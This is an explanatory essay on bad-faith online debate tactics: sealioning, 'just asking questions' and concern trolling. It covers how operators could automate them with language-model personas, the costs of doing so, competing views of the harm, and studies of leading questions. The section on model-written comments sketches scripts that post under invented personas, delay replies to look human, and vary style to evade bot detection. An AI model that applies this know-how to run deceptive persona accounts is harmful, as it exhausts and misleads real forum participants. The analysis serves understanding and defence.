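# Language models as bad-faith debaters in online deliberation

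## Bad-faith debate and its tactics

Bad-faith debate is taking part in a discussion while hiding one's real aim, such as wearing out or discrediting the other participants instead of exchanging reasons with them. Users of blogs, forums and social media have named several of its tactics, including sealioning, "just asking questions" and concern trolling. Each relies on comments that look like ordinary, often unusually polite, participation. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can easily write such comments in large numbers, so these tactics now take much less of a person's patience and spare time.

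In an invented example of sealioning, a town forum is discussing whether to keep a trial bus lane. Ines writes that the lane has cut four minutes from the average bus journey and that the council should make it permanent. Graham replies, "Interesting, do you have a source for that?" This is a normal request, and Ines links to the council's report. Graham thanks her but doesn't discuss anything in the report. He asks instead for an independent source, since the council is hardly neutral. Ines finds a university's evaluation of a similar lane elsewhere. Graham then asks how she defines "average", whether she can rule out the school holidays as the cause, and what happened to shop takings, though she had made no claim about them. Ines would need the evening to answer properly a comment that Graham wrote in a minute.

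Ines says that the report deals with the holidays and that she has answered enough questions. "I'm only trying to have a civil discussion," Graham writes. "If you can't back up your opinion, that's fine, just say so." He addresses this to her but means it for everyone else reading. She tells him to read the report or leave her alone, and he replies that he has been polite throughout. Few people who join the thread now will scroll up to the two sources she already supplied, so they will see a calm man asking for evidence and an irritated woman refusing to give it.

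Graham has spoiled a deliberation, a discussion in which people exchange reasons about a shared question and are open to changing their view. *Modeling Appropriate Language in Argumentation* (2023), which sets out a scheme for labelling unsuitable arguments, divides a participant's commitment to a debate into seriousness and openness. Graham's questions look serious enough, and his lack of openness shows only in what he does with the answers. In *Just Asking! On “Friendly” Forms of Harassment*, Claeys (2024) takes a rough test of good faith from Emily Sullivan and colleagues. A person passes if some conceivable evidence or argument from the other side would change their mind. Graham fails because nothing Ines could have linked to would have changed his.

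The test does not require people to try to persuade their opponent. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of how people respond to fake news online, considers users who keep arguing although they know they will not convince the other person. It adopts the rhetoric scholar Marc Angenot's explanation that they are addressing an invisible third party who might judge them to be right. Many sincere people argue for onlookers in this way, but the same onlookers also provide an audience for a commenter who only wants to make someone look bad.

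### Sealioning

Sealioning is named after "The Terrible Sea Lion", a strip David Malki published in his webcomic *Wondermark* on 19 September 2014. A woman remarks that she could do without sea lions. A sea lion appears, asks her for evidence of anything bad a sea lion has ever done to her, and follows her and her companion home, where it keeps asking in the bedroom and at breakfast. The strip came out during Gamergate, a harassment campaign against women in the video game industry. Participants sent death and rape threats but also, as Claeys describes, swarmed their targets with innocent-looking questions. According to Know Your Meme's *sea lioning*, a Reddit user proposed "sealioning" as a term for this behaviour on 9 October. Two weeks later, Malki noted on his blog that "sea lion" had become a verb.

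Sealioning is pursuing someone with persistent, polite requests for evidence or answers that the asker does not sincerely want. Later writers most often quote Amy Johnson's account of it, from her 2017 essay for Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, "The Multiple Harms of Sea Lions". In the passage reproduced in the Center's *'Sealioning' Is A Common Trolling Tactic On Social Media*, Johnson describes sealioning as a fusion of persistent questioning, often about basic or tangential matters or easily found facts, with a loud insistence on reasonable debate. The questioning drains the target's "patience, attention, and communicative effort", and the insistence on reason makes the target look unreasonable when that effort runs out.

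The two harms reinforce each other. Asking a question takes less effort than answering it, so the target tires first and either writes something curt or stops replying. Either reaction then seems to prove that the target had no argument. Claeys calls this a double bind, because the target gives up time and risks losing her temper if she answers, but seems to concede if she refuses. Johnson likened the tactic to a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a computer with legitimate-looking requests until it can no longer serve anyone.

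In another passage in Merriam-Webster's *What is 'Sealioning'?*, Johnson notes that people have no clear norms for responding beyond the standard advice, "Don't feed the troll", which may help one person in the moment but does not address the wider damage to trust and learning. Claeys adds that the debate also does political harm by working as a kind of filibuster, since nobody has to act as long as everyone is still talking. Ines, for example, is not writing to her councillor while she is looking up shop takings.

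### Just asking questions

"Just asking questions" means phrasing an accusation or claim as a question, so that it spreads without the asker having to defend it. The tactic is named after the defence its users fall back on. It is much older than the internet. An early example is Bertrand Russell's essay *16 Questions on the Assassination*, which insinuated that someone other than Lee Harvey Oswald had killed President Kennedy. Writers on ancient astronauts later made the form popular.

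In the bus lane thread, a user might post, "Has anyone looked into who owns the land along the route?" The user has claimed nothing, yet readers now suspect that a councillor stands to profit. An essay from the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, explains this tactic through presuppositions, the assumptions built into a question. This question assumes that the ownership of the land is relevant to the decision. *Insincere Questions* points out that most definitions of lying cover only assertions, so the asker can lead people to a belief without saying anything that counts as a lie.

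To deny the accusation in an insinuating question, the target must first spell it out, which repeats it, and then prove a negative. If she objects to the insinuation, the asker can claim to have meant only the literal words and ask why a simple question has upset her. Meanwhile, the matter looks unsettled to onlookers. In *Just-asking questions*, the linguist Tom Roberts describes questions that steer a conversation towards finding an answer even though nobody in it knows the answer. A single comment can do this, so the asker need not pursue anyone or return to the thread.

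In *Is this a bullshit question?*, Robinson, Alfano and Astola (2025) consider why this is wrong if no one has lied. They argue that questions asked with no regard for truth or inquiry tend to obstruct inquiry, disrespect the listener's ability to reason, and lead gullible audiences into dangerous lines of investigation. They call such questions wrong *pro tanto*, meaning wrong unless something weightier excuses them, and allow that some are arguably excused.

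### Concern trolling

A concern troll poses as a worried supporter of a side to weaken or divide it. In *new (to me) lexical item*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, the lexicographer Ben Zimmer (2012) found the "'concerned' troll" in a blog's list of troll types from 14 January 2005. By July 2005, a newsgroup user had accused someone of "doing a concern-troll" by claiming to be a registered Democrat troubled by the party's direction. *Time* magazine printed a definition in December 2006.

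A concern troll poses as a supporter of a cause in order to weaken it. In a debate over a bus lane, such a user might write, "I've backed this bus lane from the start," then worry that the campaign is starting to look extreme and perhaps suggest dropping the matter until after the election. A column on the liberal site Daily Kos compares such advice to a poisoned apple, since it harms whoever takes it. The New York Sun's *Rep. Bass's Aide Resigns After Deceptive Blog Posts* reported that in 2006 an aide to the Republican congressman Charles Bass posed on liberal blogs as a supporter of Bass's opponent and suggested that donors look elsewhere, until the bloggers traced the posts to the House of Representatives' server.

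Even when nobody takes the advice, supporters spend their time debating their own tactics with someone who wants them to lose, and may begin to suspect one another. Outsiders reading along see a side losing confidence in itself. The speaker is lying about who they are, so evidence from outside the conversation can expose the lie, as it did with the aide, but insincere curiosity leaves no such evidence.

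### Sincere questions and unprovable motives

Johnson defines the sea lion's questions as "intended maliciously". Claeys, writing in the philosophy journal *Hypatia*, thinks malice is not necessary. She counts the Gamergate participants, who set out to exhaust and discredit their targets, as ill-willed sea lions. Her example of a good-willed one is a Belgian television host who interviewed the Belgian-Iranian actress and playwright Sachli Gholamalizad in 2020. The host had invited Gholamalizad out of interest, was friendly, and thanked her for what he learned. But he asked her several times whether the racism she had experienced was real, and kept doubting it after she answered in detail. They spent much of the conversation on this instead of her films.

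Claeys counts both as harassment. She uses the legal scholar Anita Bernstein's definition of harassment as unwelcome conduct with "the purpose or effect of creating a hostile environment". The Gamergate participants had the purpose, and the host, she argues, produced the effect. She holds him responsible for it on the basis of the philosopher José Medina's concept of culpable ignorance, which says people are to blame for not knowing what someone in their position could reasonably be expected to know. Because the host was preparing a national broadcast about racism, she argues, he should have known that racism exists. She would not call it harassment if he had asked once, listened and moved on, or if a fellow feminist wrote to a game developer with real worries about the industry. Claeys also describes the host as acting in bad faith, but she means it in Jean-Paul Sartre's sense of deceiving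 oneself, not in the sense of hiding an aim from others.

In *Of Course The Sea Lion Is Right*, the journalist Jesse Singal rejects most uses of the labels "sea lion" and "just asking questions". Calling someone a sea lion accuses them of bad faith, he writes, which is usually hard to prove because "you can't look inside someone's head". In his experience, people use both labels when they have said something controversial in public and do not want to defend it. He also sides with the sea lion in the comic, who overhears a woman wishing his whole species away and politely asks her why. Singal says a film fan pestering someone who disliked *Ant-Man* would clearly be a pest, but he thinks the sea lion has a real reason to ask. He does not defend following people into their homes, and he accepts that anyone may block a questioner who becomes too aggressive.

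Singal offers only his own experience, not a count of cases, but others report the same thing. For *The View from the Other Side* (2017), Jhaver, Chan and Bruckman interviewed thirteen users of r/KotakuInAction, a Reddit forum for Gamergate supporters. The forum had adopted sealioning as a point of pride. Its members expected one another to produce evidence, and its banner showed a cartoon heroine riding a sea lion. One member said he was blocked as a sea lion after asking for gun statistics from 1980 during a debate. The interviewees had volunteered, and the researchers suspected that they were among the forum's most moderate members, so their account of themselves deserves some skepticism, though some of them plausibly did want the evidence they asked for. The other labels can be misused in the same way. In *Making up a new Brendan*, Brendan Nyhan complained that partisans were using "concern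 troll" to dismiss any critic who asked for civility.

Malki's own view doesn't fit neatly into either camp. In Wondermark's *2014 Errata*, he told readers who thought the woman was a bigot that the sea lion stands for behavior, which people choose, and not for a kind of person. He later told Maclean's (2021), in *Sealioning*, that he was objecting to the idea that "any random patient stranger" is entitled to as much of someone's attention as they want. That objection applies even if the stranger sincerely wants to know.

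Singal's objection is therefore strongest against definitions that require malice, such as Johnson's. It is weaker against Claeys, who can cite what the host did after he had his answer. But her standard depends on what a person ought to know already, which is also open to dispute. Racism in Belgium may be an easy case, but on the bus lane, or on most live political questions, the two sides disagree about which facts are settled, and each could find the other culpably ignorant.

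Bad-faith debate is hard for forum moderators and others to act on because a curious reader and Graham can both ask, "Do you have a source for that?" A forum's rules can have moderators guess the motive behind the question or wait and judge the person's conduct over time.

Judging comments one at a time does not avoid this problem. In *In Bad Faith*, Chen, Leitch and colleagues (2026) had people label 397 replies to posts by news organisations and US government agencies on X, using a list of visible features instead of motives. Two coders agreed on 87.7% of the replies, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.64 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect), and the final labels put 68.3% of the replies in bad faith. Sarcasm, aggression and personal attacks counted as bad faith, and a respectful tone and genuine questions counted as good faith, so Ines's "read the report or leave me alone"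 would probably fail and Graham's first two comments would probably pass. The 68.3% figure is therefore much better evidence of how hostile these replies are than of hidden aims.

Conduct over time is better evidence. A moderator can check whether a user acknowledged Ines's answers, whether the demands changed each time she met one, and how much of the burden fell on her. This check will still catch some people who are sincere but tiresome, though Malki would not object to that. It also fails when the questions are spread across many users. If forty users each ask Ines one polite question, she is as worn out as if Graham had asked all forty, but no single user's record shows a pattern. Some of the forty may not know about the others.

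### When a language model writes the comments

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing to predict the next word or word fragment, adjusting its internal numbers to reduce its errors. They then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. An operator (the person or organisation running the model) can make it post as a forum user with ordinary software. A script watches the forum for new comments and copies the thread into a prompt, the text that the model is to continue. The script adds standing instructions that describe a persona (an invented identity with a biography and opinions) and what the operator wants the account to achieve. It then posts the model's reply under the account's name. The script can also store past exchanges to keep the persona consistent, wait a few minutes so that the timing looks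 human, and run hundreds of accounts in the same way. More recent systems, called agents, can find the threads and use the website themselves once the operator has set a goal.

If a model had written Graham's comments, it would be less clear who was acting in bad faith. Bad faith requires a hidden aim, and the operator is the most obvious candidate for having one. People seem reluctant to attribute one to the software. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), 28 participants considered a scene in which a chatbot helping to plan a holiday made increasingly fantastical suggestions. Fifteen judged this bad behaviour, but the most common complaint was that the chatbot had said something untrue without intending to, and far fewer spoke of deception. However, that chatbot was openly a chatbot, and its user had asked for help. Someone arguing with Graham would have no reason to assume that his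 untruths were unintentional.

Looking for bad faith only in the operator misses important cases. An operator might sincerely believe that debate would improve if every factual claim met a request for evidence, and set a model to make those requests all day. This would be an automated version of Claeys's good-willed sea lion, and it would tire its targets just as much. If the account also claimed to be a local bus driver, it would deceive readers about who was speaking, even if the operator meant well. A model can also seem open to persuasion when the operator is not. It can write "fair point, you've changed my mind" while the operator's aim stays the same, and the script can raise the same objection in the next thread an hour later.

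How to judge a bad-faith bot depends on what one wants to do about it. Blame belongs with the operator, who chose the aim and the disguise. A moderator, or a target deciding whether to reply, has only the behaviour to go on, and can judge it without settling whether a program can intend anything. Automation can also make bad faith easier to prove. A human sea lion can keep the motive to himself, but an operator has to put at least some of it into the instructions. A careful operator might write only "ask this user to support each claim" and leave out the reason. But a prompt that orders the model to keep demanding sources and never accept one is proof of the bad faith that Singal says is so hard to prove, although the people in the thread normally don't get to read it.

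## Three views of what language models add

Everyone in this debate accepts that a language model could write Graham's comments, but they disagree about how much that changes. According to the labour view, the time that bad-faith debate takes used to limit it, and models have removed that limit. According to the attention view, text was never scarce, and the hard part is still getting people to read it and care. According to the exhaustion view, a tactic such as sealioning does its damage by tiring people out, pulling the discussion off topic and making participants distrust one another, so counting changed minds is the wrong way to measure its effect.

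### Labour as the limit

Human sea lions get bored. To wear Ines down, Graham has to read her answers closely enough to find new questions, stay polite while she loses her temper, and come back the next day. "Just asking questions" takes less patience, but someone who wants to do it in every local forum has to tailor each insinuation to its thread. A concern troll has to pose convincingly as a supporter, with a history in the movement and the right vocabulary, and remember what that supporter said in earlier months.

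A language model supplies most of what a concern troll needs at almost no cost. Its thirtieth question can be as courteous as its first, and it can phrase one insinuation in forty ways. The operator's script keeps the persona consistent. Some of a concern troll's problems remain. Charles Bass's aide, for example, was identified through a server, which better prose would not have hidden.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, take the labour argument furthest. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, work towards shared goals while varying their tone and content, and adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond. The agents also need little human oversight and can operate on several platforms. Older botnets, by contrast, mostly repeated messages on a schedule to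 push them up the rankings.

Schroeder and colleagues start with a campaign that seems to have achieved little. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that paid people to post under false names, ran an operation on Twitter. One per cent of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues use the case to illustrate the limits of an operation run by people. Staff cost money, post at a human pace and can try only a few versions of a message. They argue that with a swarm of accounts run by language models, one operator could manage thousands of personas, test variants continuously and keep whichever ones get a response. The accounts could also stay in a community for months and slowly shift the way its members talk. Personas with their own slang and irregular hours would be harder to catch, because detection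 systems look for accounts that behave suspiciously alike.

In the bus lane thread, an operator might run forty personas, including a parent worried about the school run and a shopkeeper worried about deliveries. If the software records that Ines answers questions about method at length and ignores questions about cost, it could send her more questions about method, each from a different persona.

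The forty accounts would also influence other readers. People adjust their opinions to what their peers seem to think more than to evidence, so a thread full of doubtful residents can sway readers whom no single argument would have swayed. Schroeder and colleagues call the result a synthetic consensus and connect it to the "wisdom of crowds", the finding that a group's pooled judgement can beat an expert's. Pooling works because independent errors tend to cancel. If each person's guess has an error with variance σ², the average of *n* independent guesses has error variance σ²/*n*, so averaging the guesses of forty real residents would cut the variance to a fortieth. Forty accounts with one operator share the same error, so averaging doesn't reduce it. A reader who takes them for forty separate judgements gives the operator's opinion forty times its proper weight, and may then repeat it to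 others.

The paper offers these harms as conditional claims, which depend on how platforms rank and moderate posts. A later paper with the same lead author is more explicit about the lack of cases. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, find no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence campaigns at scale. They set out a ladder with four levels:

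1. People use models to write, translate or vary messages.
2. People direct a set of accounts with distinct invented identities.
3. Agents change their messages and targets in response to reactions, with less supervision.
4. Agents revise the campaign's intermediate goals themselves.

They expect mixed teams of people and models to come before autonomous swarms, and call the fourth level speculative. But an automated Graham, a persona with standing instructions to keep asking for sources, belongs near the second level, and all of its parts already exist. The labour view is therefore better supported for sealioning than for the self-directing swarms in the 2025 paper's title.

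### What a reply costs

A rough calculation shows how far the price of a comment has fallen. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that champion debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply. At that speed, a person writes about 38 replies an hour (3,600 ÷ 95). At £12 an hour, which the researchers paid ordinary members of the public, each reply costs about 32 pence. At the £30 an hour the debaters earned, each costs about 79 pence. A reply that only says "Source?" takes far less time to write.

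Figures from real operations are of the same order of magnitude. In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, Musser (2023) collected press reports on pay and quotas at Russian troll farms, businesses that hire people to post under false names. In 2022, one troll farm, Cyber Front Z, offered $1.41 to $2.78 an hour and expected 200 comments a shift. Operators of Twitter accounts at the Internet Research Agency had an easier quota of five or six tweets an hour. Across the full range of wages and quotas, Musser estimated that a post cost between 6 cents and $1.91, with an average of 44 cents.

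AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text that Anthropic's *Pricing* page puts at roughly three-quarters of an English word. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* page lists that small model from $0.10 per million tokens of input and $0.50 per million tokens of output. OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6 Luna. Suppose that the thread, the persona and the instructions come to 3,000 tokens, and that the model produces 500. About 100 of those would be the reply itself. The rest would be reasoning, the working text that a model generates before it answers, which users cannot switch off in Haiku 5.5, as Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, points out. The reply then costs

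3,000 × $0.10/1,000,000 + 500 × $0.50/1,000,000 = $0.00055,

or about a twentieth of a cent. The larger Claude Sonnet 5.5, at $2 and $10 per million tokens, would write it for 1.1 cents.

The sum should also include Ines's time. If she needs ten minutes to find a source, read it and write an answer, and her time is also worth £12 an hour, each answer costs her £2.

| | Time for one comment | Cost of one | Cost of 100 |
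|---|---|---|---|
| Graham asks, at £12 an hour | 95 seconds | 32p | £32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 asks | seconds | 1.1 cents | $1.10 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna asks | seconds | 0.055 cents | 5.5 cents |
| Ines answers, at £12 an hour | 10 minutes | £2 | £200 |

When Graham writes his own questions, Ines spends a little over six minutes answering for every minute he spends writing. A hundred questions take him more than two and a half hours, so he will probably stop at some point. With a small model, generating a hundred questions costs less than a postage stamp, and answering them would still take Ines nearly seventeen hours.

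The sum assumes that nobody checks the model's replies before they go out. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) had already compared the cost of writing by hand with the model's charge plus a reviewer's time. Musser adds that a reviewer will throw some drafts away. Let *w* be the hourly wage and *L* the number of posts a person writes in an hour. Let α be how many times faster that person reviews a draft than writes one, *p* the share of drafts that are usable, and *IC* the model's charge for each draft. Using the model is cheaper when

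(*w*/α*L* + *IC*)/*p* < *w*/*L*.

If Graham reviews five times faster than he writes and can use half the drafts, his cost falls from 32 pence to about 13 pence, nearly all of it still for his own time. Musser, calculating this way, estimates a saving of up to about 70%, which is useful to a propagandist but far less than one would infer from the table.

In 2023 Musser expected most campaigns to keep their reviewers, because quality and consistency matter to those campaigns. Musser makes an exception in a footnote for campaigns that aim to distract, where the quality of individual posts may not matter and full automation may work. Sealioning looks much more like this exception than like ordinary propaganda. A question about the bus lane can take up ten minutes of Ines's evening even if it is too clumsy to persuade anyone that the lane should be scrapped. Bad-faith debaters may therefore save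 more by using models than people who are trying to persuade would.

The sum also leaves out most of a campaign's costs. An operator needs accounts, must replace those that moderators ban, and has to find threads that people are reading. Musser excludes these costs and notes that for some operations they may be higher than the cost of the writing. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues likewise warn that experiments with cheap text do not establish the price of a complete campaign. If, for illustration, an account cost $1 and lasted for twenty comments, it would add 5 cents to each comment, about ninety times the cost of generating the text with the small model. Graham needs an account too, but he may keep his for years. So although the model's text is hundreds of times cheaper than his, the whole campaign may be only a few times cheaper.

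### Attention as the limit

The attention view starts from those omissions. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) notes that models now change people's views more than professional persuaders do in experiments, and that every political campaign and intelligence agency can use them. Yet Tadepalli finds no sign in elections or on social media that they are moving opinion. Tadepalli argues that the experiments test only "easy-mode persuasion" because they remove the hardest part of the job. A real canvasser has to get people to listen before they shut the door, but the experiments' subjects have signed up for a long conversation and tend to treat the model as a trusted source. Their willingness to take part also suggests that they do not hold their beliefs very strongly.

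One American campaign used a chatbot to text voters in 2026. Of the voters it texted, 1.7% replied, and between 10% and 20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. For every 100,000 voters texted, that is 1,700 replies and between 170 and 340 long conversations. A better chatbot might achieve more in those long conversations, but it could not argue with the 98,300 people who never replied.

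Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, reaches a similar conclusion in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026). Simon accepts the experimental results but calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Simon argues that getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs between $48 and $75 with a language model, including the cost of reaching people, and $100 by traditional methods. The saving is only between a quarter and a half, even though generating text now costs almost nothing, because cheaper text doesn't reduce what a campaign pays to reach people.

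Other writers on influence campaigns also distinguish between producing messages and having an effect. DiResta (2026) claims in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but that their influence on public opinion remains in question. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, defines persuasion broadly to include attention-grabbing, relationship-building and deception as well as argument, and places current systems between the median person and the median professional. This estimate is lower than the experiments alone would suggest because Linch gives more weight to how little influence is visible in the world. Linch is moderately uncertain about the estimate.

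This reasoning fits a stranger's text message better than it fits the bus lane thread. Graham already has Ines's attention, because she posted to get replies and the forum notifies her when they arrive. He doesn't need to attract his own audience either, because neighbours are already reading her thread about the bus lane. "Just asking questions" falls between these cases, since the same question may get many readers in a busy local thread and none when it comes from a new account with no followers. A concern troll has to earn a group's trust first, and making text easier to produce does not obviously speed that up.

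Ines's attention still limits Graham in another way, because she can withdraw it. She can block him, mute the thread or stop answering questions from people she doesn't know. A thousand automated sea lions need people who are still willing to answer them, and fewer people would be willing as word got round. The attention view therefore predicts that most of the automated questions will reach people who have stopped listening, which would still be bad for the forum.

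### Exhaustion as the harm

The idea behind the exhaustion view predates language models. In 2013 the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini wrote on Twitter that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. People now call this the bullshit asymmetry principle, or Brandolini's law. "Bullshit" here means, roughly as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word, talk by someone who does not care whether it is true. Such a person can invent a claim about shop takings in a few seconds because they do not have to check anything. Whoever refutes it has to find the takings, make sure they cover the right months, and explain all this to readers who may already have moved on.

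Brandolini's ratio was a remark, not a measurement, and the actual ratio varies a great deal. Ines could answer Graham's first question with a link in less time than he took to ask it. She can also reuse a good answer, so a false claim that many people repeat takes less work to refute each time. A sealioner prevents this by changing the question after every answer.

If Ines has an hour to spare each evening, six questions will fill it at the table's rate of ten minutes each, and Graham can write six in nine and a half minutes. One determined man could therefore always use up one contributor's free time without a language model. On a forum with 200 regular contributors, doing this to everyone would take 1,200 questions, or nearly 32 hours of writing for every evening of disruption. A small model would write them for about 66 cents. On this view, a model lets someone do to a whole forum what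 a person could previously do to only a few of its members.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues also emphasize the exhaustion argument, although they are better known for the argument about manufactured consensus. They describe a swarm's "relentless operational endurance" as a weapon against people, whose own efforts are limited. Their main example is harassment, in which thousands of personas could send a journalist or a whistleblower abuse that looks spontaneous and adapts to each response. The target may have left public life before anyone distinguishes the campaign from real criticism, in which case the operator would have succeeded without changing anyone's opinion.

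Schroeder, Cha and colleagues expect distrust to do similar damage. Once people realise that much of what they read may come from machines, they trust the platforms and one another less, and many retreat into private groups. The researchers see some good in this, since smaller groups can have better manners and more context, but members also meet fewer people who disagree with them. People who stay on the public platforms may rely on follower counts and fame to decide whom to believe, which favours celebrities and politicians over people like Ines. Anyone can also now falsely dismiss an awkward opponent as a bot. Some operators may even welcome being caught, because exposing a campaign can cause as much confusion as the campaign itself. The researchers do see one restraint, which is that platforms earn money from engagement and would want to intervene before users left in large numbers, though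 perhaps only enough to keep them from leaving.

Ines could use a model too, but the asymmetry would remain because she would still have to check its answers. Software can answer the questions for about the same twentieth of a cent it costs to ask them. But Ines cares whether her answers are true, so she has to read the source before she posts what the model says about it, while the operator can skip that step. A model might cut her ten minutes to three, but it would cut the operator's time to almost nothing. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues consider well-meaning swarms in general and doubt that they would work. Platforms tend to reward outrage over careful correction, and honest users can't deceive or impersonate people. If the defenders flooded the thread as well, its human participants would become even harder to find.

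The exhaustion view has its own weakness, because almost any outcome can seem to confirm it. On this view, a campaign does harm whether it fools people or gets caught, and if everybody ignores it, their indifference can count as lost trust. To be useful, the view needs measures that could show it is wrong. Researchers could check whether people who attract these questions post less afterwards, whether threads return to their subject, and whether trust falls among people who met automated accounts but not among similar people who did not. Warnings about AI swarms complicate the trust comparison, since they could lower trust even where no swarm exists.

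### What would settle the disagreement

The three views conflict less than they first seem to. The labour view is about what it costs to produce bad-faith comments, and the attention view is mostly about whether comments change opinions. Someone could accept Tadepalli's whole argument about elections and still expect a cheap model to ruin a town forum. The views actually disagree on a few questions of fact.

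One question is whether the tactics work even when people use them. If targets mostly ignore insincere questions and onlookers recognise them as insincere, then making them easier to produce does little harm, and both the labour view and the exhaustion view are much weaker. Each tactic has to be tested separately, though, because each has a different aim. A sea lion succeeds when Ines gives up, an insinuating question when readers grow suspicious, and a concern troll when supporters start quarrelling with each other.

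Tadepalli and Simon's view depends most on whether AI arguments persuade people outside experiments. Evidence that they persuade people there who never agreed to a conversation would undermine the pair's main claim. If studies found no such effect, that would count against the more ambitious predictions about manufactured consensus, but it would hardly affect the exhaustion view, which doesn't depend on persuasion.

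The views also rest on different assumptions about whether people can recognise an AI debater. An operator who wants forty accounts to pass for forty residents needs readers not to notice. Tadepalli doubts that a slick one-liner from an unknown account has ever changed anyone's mind, which suggests that readers discount such comments even when they can't prove who wrote them. For the exhaustion view, mistakes in both directions matter, because Ines could lose an evening to a bot she took for a neighbour, or drive a real neighbour off the forum by treating them as a bot.

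Finally, they disagree about who could stop it. If accounts and audiences are the scarce resource, forums have the most power, because they can make accounts harder to get and limit how many questions one person has to face. If cheap text is the main problem, the developers who sell it could have their models refuse such requests, or could monitor customers for abuse. In Musser's cost model, monitoring does little to deter operators once they can turn to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer watching. Refusals would also have to stop an operator whose only instruction is "ask this user to support each claim", which a teacher might write for a classroom debate.

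## What the tactics do when people use them

People used these tactics for years before language models could, and researchers have measured some of the effects. The best evidence is about onlookers, who may start to suspect someone just from hearing a leading question about that person. Researchers know less about how the tactics affect a discussion as a whole, and very little about how they affect the target, even though the main complaint about sealioning is that it exhausts the target.

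### Insinuating questions

A question such as "Has anyone looked into who owns the land along the route?" can harm a councillor only if readers assume that the asker has a reason for asking. Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982), in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, tested whether people make this assumption. They recorded interviews in which one woman asked another two sets of six questions. One set was worded as if the interviewee were outgoing, asking for instance how she would liven up a party, and the other as if she were shy. Every interviewee answered both sets, so any difference in how listeners judged her had to come from the questions or from the answers they drew out. Male students then heard the recordings and rated her from 1 (introverted) to 7 (extroverted).

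Some of the 155 students in the first experiment heard only the questions, and so learned nothing about the interviewee's personality. On average, they still rated her 4.98 after the outgoing questions and 3.77 after the shy ones, compared with 4.40 from students who heard no recording. Those who heard only the questions could tell that the questions were slanted, but were influenced anyway. The more biased a student thought the questions were, the more extreme the student's judgement tended to be (a correlation of 0.41). The researchers explain this by saying that students took the slant as a sign that the interviewer already knew something.

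In a second experiment, the researchers told half of the 198 students that the interviewer had drawn her questions at random from a fishbowl. The table shows how far apart the ratings were after the two sets of questions, in points on the seven-point scale.

| What students heard | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2, unknown origin | Experiment 2, random origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 1.21 | 1.31 | −0.02 |
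| Answers only | 1.98 | 1.18 | 1.02 |
| Questions and answers | 1.59 | 1.22 | 0.95 |

Once students believed that the questions were random, the gap disappeared among those who heard only the questions. It remained when students heard the women's answers, because the women had answered in line with what the questions assumed. Even a shy person can remember one lively party. The researchers also checked 40 earlier interviews and found that people had accepted the assumption behind a leading question 97% of the time. It made little difference whether the assumption was true of them.

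This suggests countering the insinuation about the land by showing readers that the asker has no grounds for it. If readers learned that one account had posted the same question under every transport proposal in the county, they might treat it much like a question drawn from a fishbowl. But the study's questions implied that someone was outgoing, which is a much milder suggestion than that they committed a crime. The researchers expected people to reject questions that assumed something rare or outrageous, so few councillors would go along with a question about when they took the bribe.

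Denying an accusation may not help much, however. Swann and colleagues describe 1981 research on media innuendo by Wegner and others, in which people tended to infer guilt both from an incriminating question, such as whether a man had hit his teacher, and from a statement that he had not. Kapferer's piece on denials summarises research in which innuendo was less persuasive than direct accusation but still left a bad impression, even when its source had little credibility. An anonymous account with no reputation could therefore do some damage. In an experiment, Nyhan and Reifler (2021) similarly found that readers thought less of a fictional politician who had suddenly resigned if an early report hinted at a link to a scandal investigation.

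Keeping quiet also carries risks. In *Answers and Evasions*, a study of how politicians handle questions in news interviews, Clayman (2001) argues that viewers who notice a dodge look for a reason for it. George W. Bush's evasive answers about cocaine, early in his campaign for the 2000 presidential election, led to many news stories about the evasion itself. A councillor who ignores an anonymous forum user probably risks less than a candidate on television, because readers don't expect councillors to answer everyone.

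Later experiments tested accusations closer to the ones people make online, with mixed results. Lyons, Merola and Reifler (2018), in *Not Just Asking Questions*, showed 1,018 American adults an article about the Zika epidemic in Brazil. Some read an explicit theory that a company had caused the epidemic by releasing genetically modified mosquitoes so that its parent company could profit from a vaccine. Others read the same suggestive facts without the theory, plus a Brazilian politician's question, "who benefits?" Compared with a plain account of the epidemic, the explicit version raised belief in the conspiracy by 0.76 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers are spread). The version that only hinted at the theory raised it by 0.40, about half as much. A fact-check immediately afterwards lowered belief in both groups to roughly the level of people who had read the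 plain account.

The hint also affected what people wrote in their own words. It raised the odds of a conspiratorial explanation of the epidemic nearly fivefold, although only 9% of all participants gave one. Because the politician's question came with several suggestive facts, the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the question alone.

Lyons then tried a political subject with Workman in *Explicit voter fraud conspiracy cues increase belief among co-partisans* (2022), in which 2,111 Americans read a short news article. Most of the articles quoted an elected official on a real and puzzling drop in the number of voters who skipped the minor races on the ballot. The official either accused the other party of rigging the voting machines or hinted at it by merely pointing out the drop. The accusation increased belief in rigging, mainly among people who shared the official's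 party, and lowered confidence in elections among supporters of both parties. This time the hint changed neither. Lyons and Workman warn against concluding much from that, because the hint was so faint that people may not have noticed it.

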